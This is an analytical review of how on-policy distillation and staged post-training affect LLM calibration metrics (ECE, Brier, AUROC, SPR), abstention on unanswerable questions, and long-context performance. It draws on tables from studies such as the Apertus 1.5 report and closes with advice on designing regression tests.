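Discrimination is a separate quality. It is usually measured with the AUROC, which here compares the confidence of right and wrong answers and gives half credit for ties. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a study of on-policy distillation published in April 2026, prefer strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which gives ties no credit. With $c_+$ for the confidence of a right answer and $c_-$ for that of a wrong one,

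$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_+>c_-)+\tfrac12P(c_+=c_-),\qquad \mathrm{SPR}=P(c_+>c_-)$$

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | Gap | AUROC | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 on 60 answers, 57 of them right; 0.325 on 40, 13 of them right | 0 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| C | 1.0 every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

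Models A and B both have a perfect ECE, but only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. Each of A's right answers adds $0.3^2=0.09$ and each wrong one adds $0.7^2=0.49$, for an average of 0.21, while B scores 0.116. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75. Model A would never answer and would score zero, C would always answer and lose 20 points, and B would answer 60 questions and gain 48 points.

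A model that always states its average accuracy $p$ as its confidence has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. This is a useful benchmark, because a student with a higher score would serve its users better by always stating $p$.

SPR detects a model that gives a confidence of 1.0 every time, but it also depends on how many different confidence values the model uses. If model A added a tiny random amount to each 0.7, its SPR would rise from zero to about 0.5, although its confidence would contain no new information. Its AUROC would stay at about 0.5, so it is best to report both SPR and AUROC.

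The choice of bins can change ECE a great deal. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on half its answers and 0.5 on the other half, and it gets 70% right in each half. With one bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each half, its ECE is 0.20. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE. If model A's confidence varied slightly around 0.7 and each answer had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of either 0 or 1, and the ECE would be about 0.42. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same bins and similar numbers of answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

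Changes in accuracy are a bigger problem for before-and-after comparisons. Suppose model C got 50 of 100 questions right before distillation and 70 afterwards, with a stated confidence of 1.0 on every answer both times. Its ECE, Brier score and overconfidence gap would all have fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, even though it had become no better at estimating its own uncertainty. Its SPR would have been zero both times. Evaluators should therefore read ECE alongside accuracy, mean confidence and a measure of discrimination.

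### When the teacher has seen the solution

Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that on-policy distillation makes students overconfident when the teacher has information the student lacks. In self-distillation, for example, the teacher is given a demonstration that justifies high confidence in the answer. If the student copies that confidence, it will be just as confident when it answers without the demonstration.

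The paper supports this with three propositions. The first is that a student can't tell the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, because that chance depends on what the teacher saw. The student's best estimate is an average over everything the teacher might have seen, and the paper equates that average with the student's own success rate.

The second concerns entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Write $X$ for the question, $Z$ for the extra information and $A$ for the reasoning that follows. Then

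$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)$$

The last term measures how much the extra information reveals about the reasoning. If it reveals anything, the teacher's text is more predictable than the student's would be, and matching the teacher pushes the student towards more predictable text.

The third proposition is about selection. Developers choose solutions and demonstrations that help the teacher, so it succeeds more often than the student. If the teacher solves a problem 95% of the time with the solution in view and the student solves it 40% of the time without it, a confidence of 0.95 is right for the teacher but much too high for the student.

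The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't prove that a distilled student will become more overconfident. Predictable text is different from high stated confidence, and a student that has learned to solve a problem should write more predictably. The teacher scores the student's own answer, and because it sees the solution, it could recognize a wrong answer and favour low stated confidence. The first and third propositions also describe different situations. The first assumes the teacher's average success rate equals the student's, while the third covers the helpful information that developers use, which makes the teacher's rate higher.

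All three propositions assume that the teacher has extra information, so they don't cover the more familiar kind of distillation, in which a larger teacher sees only the question. A similar problem is plausible there, because a larger model may be justifiably confident in answers that a smaller one gets wrong, but that needs separate evidence.

### What happened to confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two kinds of self-distillation on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the teacher sees a prepared demonstration. In SDPO, the student tries each question several times and the teacher sees one of the successful attempts. The tasks were chemistry questions and choosing the right tool for a request. Each pair of numbers below gives the result before and after training:

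| Model and task | Method | Mean confidence | Gap, in points | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 0.897 → 0.972 | 58.7 → 48.1 | 0.587 → 0.486 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDPO | 0.897 → 0.935 | 58.7 → 12.9 | 0.587 → 0.157 | 0.307 → 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 0.971 → 0.996 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 0.324 → 0.321 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDPO | 0.971 → 0.973 | 32.4 → 31.1 | 0.324 → 0.298 | 0.396 → 0.504 |
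| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 0.831 → 0.882 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 0.492 → 0.429 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDPO | 0.831 → 0.949 | 49.3 → 31.9 | 0.492 → 0.286 | 0.488 → 0.505 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 0.911 → 0.981 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.367 → 0.304 | 0.351 → 0.503 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDPO | 0.911 → 0.985 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.367 → 0.314 | 0.351 → 0.494 |

After distillation, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons, although the paper concludes that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. Accuracy rose more than mean confidence, which also rose in every comparison, though by only 0.002 in one. ECE and the Brier score fell in all eight.

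This improvement is partly the effect seen in model C. Qwen's accuracy in chemistry rose from 31.0% to 49.1% with SDFT. If its confidence had stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk to about 41 points. But its confidence, already far too high, also rose with training, so the gap was 48 points.

Qwen's result on tool use with SDFT shows why ECE isn't enough. ECE barely moved, from 0.324 to 0.321, while SPR fell from 0.396 to 0.085. At that SPR, AUROC can't have been higher than 0.54, even if every other pair was a tie, so the student's confidence had become almost useless for finding mistakes. The published accuracies fit a test of only 68 tasks, of which the student would have failed 22. Its SPR is about what would result if two of those failures had lower confidence than nearly all the successes. Discrimination fell in only one other comparison, Olmo in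 chemistry with SDFT, and rose in the remaining six.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in confidence came from the teacher's extra information. In the published SDFT prompt for tool use, the demonstration ends with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher could have copied. Removing that line while keeping the solution would test whether it did. SDPO uses the student's own successful attempts, and confidence rose there too, so copying a fixed 1.0 can't be the whole explanation.

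Students trained with GRPO, which is reinforcement learning without a teacher, had higher ECE than the SDPO students in three of four cases. The SDPO students were also more accurate in those three, which by itself tends to lower ECE. Still, the results give little reason to think that distillation worsens calibration more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the baseline model, Qwen3-8B, acquired its reasoning through off-policy and on-policy distillation from a much larger Qwen model. It is a proper starting checkpoint for this experiment, but its 58.7-point gap was not measured on an undistilled model.

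The paper also proposes a "scaling law of miscalibration", under which greater capability doesn't cure overconfidence, but its own chemistry results for twelve commercial and open models suggest otherwise. The least accurate model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an ECE of 0.498. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, had an ECE of 0.027 and a mean confidence equal to its accuracy of 83.8%. Several of the others had a mean confidence of 0.98 or more but got only about 60% right, so the data better support a warning about particular models than a law.

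### Teaching a student its own success rate

The proposed remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), uses the student's measured success rate in place of the confidence it would otherwise copy. The student answers each training question eight times without help, and a checker marks the answers. If three are right, the rate is 0.375. The training program replaces the confidence in both the student's answer and the example shown to the teacher with this rate. Distillation then proceeds as usual, and the student still learns its reasoning from the teacher.

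Eight attempts allow nine possible confidence values, while a single attempt would allow only 0 and 1. Using fewer than eight left the models overconfident. SDPO needs little extra computation because the student already makes several attempts at each question, but SDFT needs eight additional attempts. After training, one attempt is enough for the model to give its confidence.

The method teaches a student model how often it solves similar questions. Because a good attempt and a bad attempt at the same question get the same target, the student can't learn from this method whether a particular answer is right.

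A more common approach puts calibration into the reward. RLCR, one such method, rewards a correct answer and subtracts a penalty like the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns $1-0.1^2=0.99$, a wrong one with the same confidence earns $-0.81$, and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.2 earns only $-0.04$. CAR uses a different calibration reward. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

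| Training | Chemistry: accuracy | ECE | Brier | Tool use: accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.184 | 65.7% | 0.304 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.152 | 61.9% | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| CAR | 61.6% | 0.151 | 0.148 | 60.2% | 0.181 | 0.229 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.164 |

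Across both models and both tasks, RLCR's accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower than GRPO's, while CaOPD's was at most 0.4 points lower than SDPO's. This is good evidence that calibration can improve with little or no loss of accuracy. However, CaOPD's accuracy lead over RLCR overstates what CaOPD contributes, because SDPO was already more accurate than GRPO in three of the four cases. RLCR also had a slightly lower ECE than CaOPD for Olmo in chemistry (0.229 against 0.241).

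Added to SDFT, CaOPD again lowered ECE and the Brier score and raised SPR in all four comparisons, but some students became miscalibrated in a new way. Qwen on tool use was too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others. These errors cancelled in the overconfidence gap, which fell from 32.0 points to −0.7. The paper presents this as near-perfect alignment, but ECE was still 0.228. In three of the four comparisons, the Brier score was worse than $p(1-p)$, so always stating the average accuracy would have served users better. With SDPO, all four students scored better than $p(1-p)$.

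Many tasks have no automatic checker. For these, the paper measures how often the student's eight answers agree with the teacher's, though the student inherits any mistakes the teacher makes. On Qwen with SDFT, this gave an ECE of 0.271 in chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, compared with 0.266 and 0.228 with the checker.

### Confidence outside the training domain

The results above come from the domain in which each student trained. For SDFT, Zhang, Peng and colleagues also trained students on one task and tested them on the other:

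| Model | Training | Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tool use | Chemistry | 30.9% → 36.7% | 0.897 → 0.961 | 0.587 → 0.599 |
| Qwen | Chemistry | Tool use | 64.7% → 66.2% | 0.971 → 0.991 | 0.324 → 0.329 |
| Olmo | Tool use | Chemistry | 33.8% → 32.9% | 0.831 → 0.903 | 0.492 → 0.574 |
| Olmo | Chemistry | Tool use | 54.4% → 50.0% | 0.911 → 0.872 | 0.367 → 0.381 |

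ECE rose in all four cases. Three of the increases are too small to mean much alone, but Olmo's in chemistry is substantial. Its accuracy there hardly changed, so almost all of the increase came from higher confidence. This is stronger evidence that self-distillation can damage calibration than any of the in-domain ECE figures.

CaOPD's effect on calibration transferred only partly between tasks. When Qwen trained on tool use, its ECE in chemistry was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 without it. When it trained on chemistry with CaOPD, it remained overconfident on tool use, with a mean confidence of 0.954, an accuracy of 64.7% and an ECE of 0.307.

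The paper also reports "calibration forgetting", in which a model keeps its abilities through successive rounds of training but loses its calibration. After SDFT training on tool use and then on chemistry, Qwen had an ECE of 0.513 and an SPR of 0.230 on the chemistry test, compared with 0.486 and 0.387 after chemistry training alone. With CaOPD, the same sequence gave an ECE of 0.126 and an SPR of 0.662.

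But this experiment doesn't measure forgetting, because the test covers the task the student learned last. Measuring forgetting would require testing tool use after the first round and again after the chemistry training. The results do suggest that earlier training on another task can make a student's confidence less useful. In the reverse order, Qwen finished with an accuracy of 64.7% on tool use, the same as when it started. Over the same training, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.352 and SPR fell from 0.396 to zero. This is a clear regression, because the student could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

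CaOPD can also overcorrect in this setting. After training on chemistry and then tool use, Olmo got 67.6% of the tool tasks right, but its mean stated confidence was only 0.427. Its Brier score was 0.331, worse than the 0.294 it had with plain SDFT.

### Abstention after reasoning training

Some of the best evidence that distillation can make a model less cautious comes from questions with no good answer. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, some of which they made by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall, so they also measure precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, which was generally high.

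One study compared two reasoning models, the 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama student and the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, with their starting checkpoints. Abstention dropped by 24% on average, which is a regression in the strict sense because each model was compared with the one it was trained from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which s1.1's accuracy had improved.

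The models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the original models' answers did, but their final replies were still definite. This suggests that the students could often detect a problem but did not tell the user. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar results. It compares seven reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributes the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. The reasoning models identified missing information early, yet they reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

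Token limits don't seem to explain the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues let the models reason for up to 4,000 tokens before forcing a final answer, but raising s1.1's limit from 512 tokens to 4,000 improved its accuracy while its abstention stayed level or got worse. The grader is a bigger concern. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters classified replies as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on replies from two models that don't write long reasoning. If it was worse at recognizing abstention in the students' replies, the measured drop would be larger than the real one.

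The effect isn't specific to distillation. In Tülu 3, a series of open models released after each stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention on problems with missing details dropped sharply during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such prompts. A final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention overall. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which gives developers a simple partial remedy.

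### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

Yoon and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ordinary questions. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 cases. The clearest example is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student distilled from R1. It was about as accurate as the instruction-tuned Qwen model on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge (72.7% against 71.8%), so accuracy can't explain its lower ECE (0.042 against 0.129). Its AUROC was also slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769). The instruction-tuned model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than 80% of the questions.

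As in many of the safety audits, the student didn't start from the instruction-tuned model, so this doesn't show that distillation improved the student's calibration. Instruction tuning may have made that model's calibration worse.

Experiments within a single model give firmer support to the idea that the reasoning itself improves calibration. When Yoon and colleagues made the R1 student answer without reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.150. They also showed the instruction-tuned Qwen model three examples of the student's reasoning and asked it to reason the same way. The Qwen model's accuracy stayed at 70.9%, while its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784.

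A model can become better calibrated and still get worse at abstaining. Yoon and colleagues prompted each model to state its confidence on questions that had answers. Kirichenko and colleagues did not prompt for confidence in their main test, and many of their questions had no answer. A student model may therefore give accurate confidence estimates when prompted but fail to express uncertainty otherwise. A regression suite needs both kinds of test, since few users will think to ask for a probability.

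### Do words of doubt matter?

Kim and colleagues traced a student model's decline in mathematics to the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe". They also report that these words become rarer as the teacher gets more information, though this depends on how much doubt the model expressed before training.

Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the student's confidence also suffers. They used GPT-4.1 to remove the expressions of doubt from the R1 student's reasoning, then had the student restate its confidence. It became overconfident, and its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. It now stated about 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives and changed course did more harm, raising ECE to 0.161 and lowering AUROC to 0.734. This exploration seems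 to matter more than the hesitant wording for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppressing doubt has also reduced accuracy in models beyond the one in Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning test. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned each of five models on 800 of its own correct answers, written without expressions of doubt. All five did worse on the AIME competition, with the 32-billion-parameter R1 student falling from 80.0% to 43.3%.

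Self-distillation doesn't always remove these words. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), their density rose substantially during on-policy self-distillation. They were also more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so an increase may simply mean that the student is struggling. Counting these words is an easy way to detect a change in the student's style, but finding out whether its confidence has become less reliable requires comparing that confidence with its mistakes.

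### Training a model to hold back

A student trained to abstain may do so too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that come with retrieved documents, tested models trained with a method called Trust-Align. The 3-billion-parameter version raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Its starting checkpoint had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the trained model skipped. Some of this reflects a different policy, because Trust-Align teaches a model to answer only from the documents, while the benchmark also accepts answers from what the model already knows, but the regression is the same for a user who wanted an answer. A test suite should therefore report correct abstention together with the share of answerable questions the model attempts.

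Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried a less drastic approach for long answers, which usually mix right and wrong claims. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against search results and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to leave out or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. They trained the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, then put the smaller models through on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher.

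That teacher saw only what the student saw, so the argument about extra information doesn't apply to it. On a score that combines factual accuracy with the amount of correct information, Qwen3-4B rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after the first stage and to 66.1 after distillation. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1 and then to 70.6. Training the same two models only to abstain when unsure lowered their scores to 37.9 and 30.2, because they gave so much less information. The score measures the finished answers, not how often the steps that the student labels reliable are right.

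## Long context measured at each stage of training

Most of the studies so far compared a model before and after training. But developers usually train in several stages, and two measurements can't show which stage caused a loss or whether a later stage repaired it. A model's ability to use long inputs is worth testing after every stage, because a stage can severely damage it while barely changing scores on short inputs.

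### What long-context tests measure

A context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output. A window of 128,000 tokens (128K) can hold a novel, but the model may still fail to find a particular sentence in it.

RULER, a widely used benchmark, has 13 tasks, most of them synthetic, so evaluators can generate them at any length. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find a "needle", such as a number attached to a particular word, in irrelevant text. Harder versions add many similar needles or ask for several at once. In the aggregation tasks, the model must use evidence spread across the input, for example to find the most frequent words. Another task requires the model to follow a variable through a chain of assignments.

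HELMET is closer to ordinary use. Its seven categories are exact recall, answering from retrieved documents, learning from labelled examples in the prompt, citing sources, re-ranking search results, answering questions about long documents, and summarizing. The labels in the labelled-example tasks are random numbers, so the model has to read the examples and can't guess a label from its meaning (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026, *RecaLLM*).

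When a model writes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences it. Most fine-tuning examples are short, so the useful information is usually close. Training therefore rarely rewards the model for finding a fact 100,000 tokens back, and attention can shift towards nearby text. A distillation set of ordinary questions and answers also lacks examples that require distant information, even if the teacher handles long inputs well.

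### Apertus 1.5 from stage to stage

Swiss public institutions built Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) gives long-context scores for both after every stage of post-training. Their training includes some distillation, though neither is a distilled student in the full sense. Larger open models wrote some of the fine-tuning answers, which makes that stage partly off-policy distillation, and the 8B model's last stage is self-distillation.

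The developers first extended the context window in four steps, from 8,192 tokens to 262,144 (256K). Most of the data came from the mix of text, images and audio that they had used just before the extension. The rest was long documents and synthetic tasks such as counting words, putting shuffled sections back in order and finding planted facts. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of up to 16,384 tokens. These are the RULER scores after each stage, by input length:

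| Model and stage | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, context extension | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 54.8 |
| Short-context fine-tuning | 83.1 | 77.6 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Long-context fine-tuning | 86.8 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1 | 82.8 | 78.6 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Preference training | 88.2 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
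| Self-distillation | 87.4 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 68.3 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| **70B**, context extension | 86.8 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 61.8 | 51.0 |
| Short-context fine-tuning | 90.9 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 12.0 |
| Long-context fine-tuning | 90.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 43.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| Preference training | 91.7 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 65.9 | 45.6 |

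Xu and colleagues call the context extension the decisive step. At 64K, the new models scored 67.5 and 71.9, well above the 55.5 and 57.3 of the previous generation, Apertus 1.0. But the new models had also trained on trillions of additional tokens before the extension, and the published scores don't include a measurement between the two steps, so the improvement can only be credited to both together.

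The damage from short-context fine-tuning is much easier to trace to a stage of training. The 8B model lost 3.7 points at 16K, about the length of the longest training examples, and 19.2 points at 32K. The 70B model gained slightly at lengths up to 32K but lost 39 points at 256K. A test suite that stopped at 64K would have shown its average score rising from 80.8 to 82.3. Following earlier research, Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to attention becoming biased towards local patterns. The results by length fit this explanation, but the scores don't measure attention directly.

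The 8B model's score at 64K fell from 67.5 to 40.5 during training, then recovered to 68.3, so testing only at the beginning and end would have shown almost no change. Because the developers knew when the score fell, they knew where to aim a repair, and they added a second round of fine-tuning at the full 262,144 tokens. Only about 1% of the tokens in this round were long text, which for the 8B model meant roughly 2,700 synthetic documents. The round also included a good deal of long image and audio data.

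The repair worked on RULER, but the stage also added 35 billion tokens to the 8B model's training, over two-thirds of them from short examples. Training a copy on only the short examples would show how much of the recovery came from the long ones. Each stage changes several things at once, so knowing at which stage a loss or recovery happened narrows down the cause but doesn't isolate it.

HELMET shows a less complete recovery:

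| Stage | 8B: 8K | 8B: 32K | 8B: 128K | 70B: 8K | 70B: 32K | 70B: 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension | 45.1 | 40.7 | 36.5 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 37.8 |
| Short-context fine-tuning | 41.0 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 46.6 | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| Long-context fine-tuning | 42.9 | 29.2 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 42.1 | 35.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 29.1 | 19.7 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 34.7 |
| Preference training | 48.5 | 36.1 | 23.1 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
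| Self-distillation | 48.3 | 36.3 | 23.1 | | | |

At 128K, long-context fine-tuning restored 95% of the points the 8B model had lost on RULER but only 45% of those it had lost on HELMET. One likely reason is that the synthetic tasks in the fine-tuning data, such as counting words and finding planted facts, closely resemble RULER's tasks. The finished 8B model was 13 points below its extension checkpoint on HELMET at 128K, while the finished 70B model was above its checkpoint at every HELMET length.

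Reinforcement learning and preference training used no long documents, yet RULER scores mostly rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that gains on short inputs carry over to long ones. The effect of reinforcement learning was small except in the 8B model at 256K, where it added 3.9 points. Preference training added much more on HELMET, including 7.4 points for the 8B model at 8K, which means much of that gain had little to do with length. Some of it may come from the scoring, because three of the HELMET settings used word overlap (ROUGE) instead of the usual judge model, and preference training had nearly doubled the length of the 70B model's answers.

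The self-distillation stage, which taught the model to follow a published charter of values, changed no RULER score by more than one point and no HELMET score by more than 0.2. This suggests that the stage did little harm to long-context performance, but it is weak evidence about the effect of distilling thousands of mathematics solutions.

Training on shorter inputs doesn't always make a model worse at handling long ones. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on inputs of about 16,000 tokens and report that two Qwen2.5 models became better at 128K-token tasks. Their hardest training examples hid the question behind a chain of random keys scattered through the documents, and the training set also included 1,024 plain retrieval tasks to preserve that skill. Whitecross and Rahimi used inputs of at most 10,000 tokens to train a 7B Qwen model to copy passages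 word for word while reasoning, and its RULER score at 128K rose from 66.8 to 82.9. The length of the training examples may therefore matter less than what they make a model look up. But both projects relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which could also explain why they avoided the Apertus collapse.

### R1 students reading many documents

A study from July 2025 found that distillation improved the use of long inputs. Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, compared four of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with the models they had started from. Each question came with 10 to 80 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers placed that document at ten evenly spaced positions and averaged the results. They also asked the questions with no documents at all, a closed-book test of what the model remembers. Each pair of numbers gives the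 percentage of exact answers before and after distillation:

| Model | No documents | 10 documents | 80 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 31.2 → 22.6 | 54.9 → 62.9 | 47.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 38.2 → 30.7 | 68.1 → 70.5 | 48.2 → 61.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 40.2 → 40.7 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 55.5 → 65.0 |
| Llama 70B | 67.4 → 56.1 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 71.5 → 76.3 |

With 80 documents, the 14B student gained 13.3 points. Asking its starting checkpoint to reason step by step added only 2.9 points, so the prompt explains little of the gain. The student's accuracy also depended less on where the answer was. In sample transcripts, the students went through the documents one at a time and checked them against each other. Wang, Li and Zeng attribute the improvement to this.

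Closed-book recall fell in three of the four students. This makes the gains with documents more convincing, because better memory can't explain them, but it is also a regression for anyone who uses the model without search. The scores of the three smaller pairs fit a test of about 199 questions, so the 14B student would have lost 15 answers and the 8B student 17. Without results matched by question, the p-values are about 0.11 and 0.05, so neither drop is conclusive alone. The 70B student's drop is larger, at 11.3 points. As with other kinds of forgetting, some of the lost answers may still be in the weights.

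The study can't show that long-context ability survives distillation in general. All its questions were of one type, with the answer in a single document. The inputs were also short, since 80 documents of 150 to 200 tokens each come to 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, about a tenth of the models' 128K windows. Apertus 8B lost fewer than four RULER points at that length after the fine-tuning that ruined its performance at 256K, so the R1 students could have had a similar collapse at longer lengths without the study detecting it.

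The study used the right baseline for measuring what distillation changed, but three of the four starting checkpoints were base models. These may have lost points because their answers weren't in the expected form, and almost any post-training would have helped with that. The 70B student, the only one that started from an instruction-tuned model, gained nothing with 10 documents and 4.8 points with 80. Its results are probably a better guide to what reasoning distillation adds to a finished assistant.

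### Lost in thought

Long reasoning can also interfere with retrieval. In April 2026, Whitecross and Rahimi gave models a large table of keys and random values, with 4K to 128K tokens of text. In the direct task, the prompt named the key. In the other task, the model had to solve a mathematics problem to get the key before looking up the value.

| Model | Direct, 4K–32K | After mathematics, 4K–32K | Direct, 64K–128K | After mathematics, 64K–128K |
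|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

Accuracy on the mathematics stayed high, so the models were mostly failing at the lookup. To find out why, the researchers took cases with a correct solution and stopped the model where it began to look for the value. They then inserted the right key and the exact characters that preceded the value in the table, so the model only had to copy the value. The Llama Instruct model still succeeded only 40.7% of the time at the shorter lengths, about half its rate on the direct task. In one example, Qwen3-8B had listed more than 250 keys from memory and then invented a value, and it invented the same value again after the text was inserted.

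Whitecross and Rahimi call this effect "lost in thought", and suggest that the reasoning fills the context with related text that interferes with copying. That can't be the whole explanation for the R1 student. At the shorter lengths, it attempted a lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the problem. Its smaller gap between the two tasks is no sign of robustness either, because it reasoned at even greater length on the direct task and was already worse at it than the Llama Instruct model. (That model was not the student's starting checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't measure a loss from distillation.)

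The Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered direct lookup scores by 9.3 points at the shorter lengths and raised scores for lookup after mathematics by 5.8. This helps reconcile the experiment with the results for the R1 students, where long reasoning helped. Reasoning is useful for comparing documents but not for copying a random string, which requires only precision.

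### How the harness changes the score

Long-context benchmarks often end the prompt with the opening words of an answer, such as "The number is", and allow only a short completion. This suits a base model, which might otherwise ramble. Whitecross and Rahimi warn that answer-only prompts can disadvantage reasoning models, and used ordinary chat prompts for RULER and HELMET instead. An answer prefix makes a model skip its reasoning, so the score measures performance in a mode that users may never see.

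The prefix can hide a regression. If it has the same effect on Qwen3-8B as turning thinking off, a direct lookup test at the shorter lengths would show about 82%, while users with thinking on would get about 73%. The prefix can also make a student appear to have regressed if the student answers well only after reasoning and the test leaves no room for reasoning.

Limits on output tokens can also make a gain look like a loss. Suppose a starting checkpoint answers briefly and gets 85% right. Its distilled student would get 90% right with enough room, but 30% of its answers hit the limit before the student finishes reasoning. If those answers would have been right as often as the others, the student scores 63%, and a gain of 5 points looks like a loss of 22. The context window also limits the output. An input of 128,000 tokens in a window of 131,072 leaves 3,072 for the output, fewer than the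 4,096 that Wang, Li and Zeng allowed. A team should therefore report how many answers were cut off at each input length.

Software errors in preparing a model for evaluation can look like a loss of ability. While training Apertus, Xu and colleagues found that converting checkpoints for evaluation had silently dropped a setting for encoding token positions. This made the converted models do worse than the originals and accounted for part of an apparent regression.

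### A grid instead of an average

A long-context regression test needs to vary at least four things:

| Dimension | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | 4K, 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K | Losses may begin just beyond the longest training example |
| Position of evidence | Beginning, middle, end | Models often miss information in the middle |
| Task | Exact lookup, a question about documents, mathematics then lookup, counting across the input | Reasoning can help one task and harm another |
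| Thinking | On, off | The same weights can behave differently |

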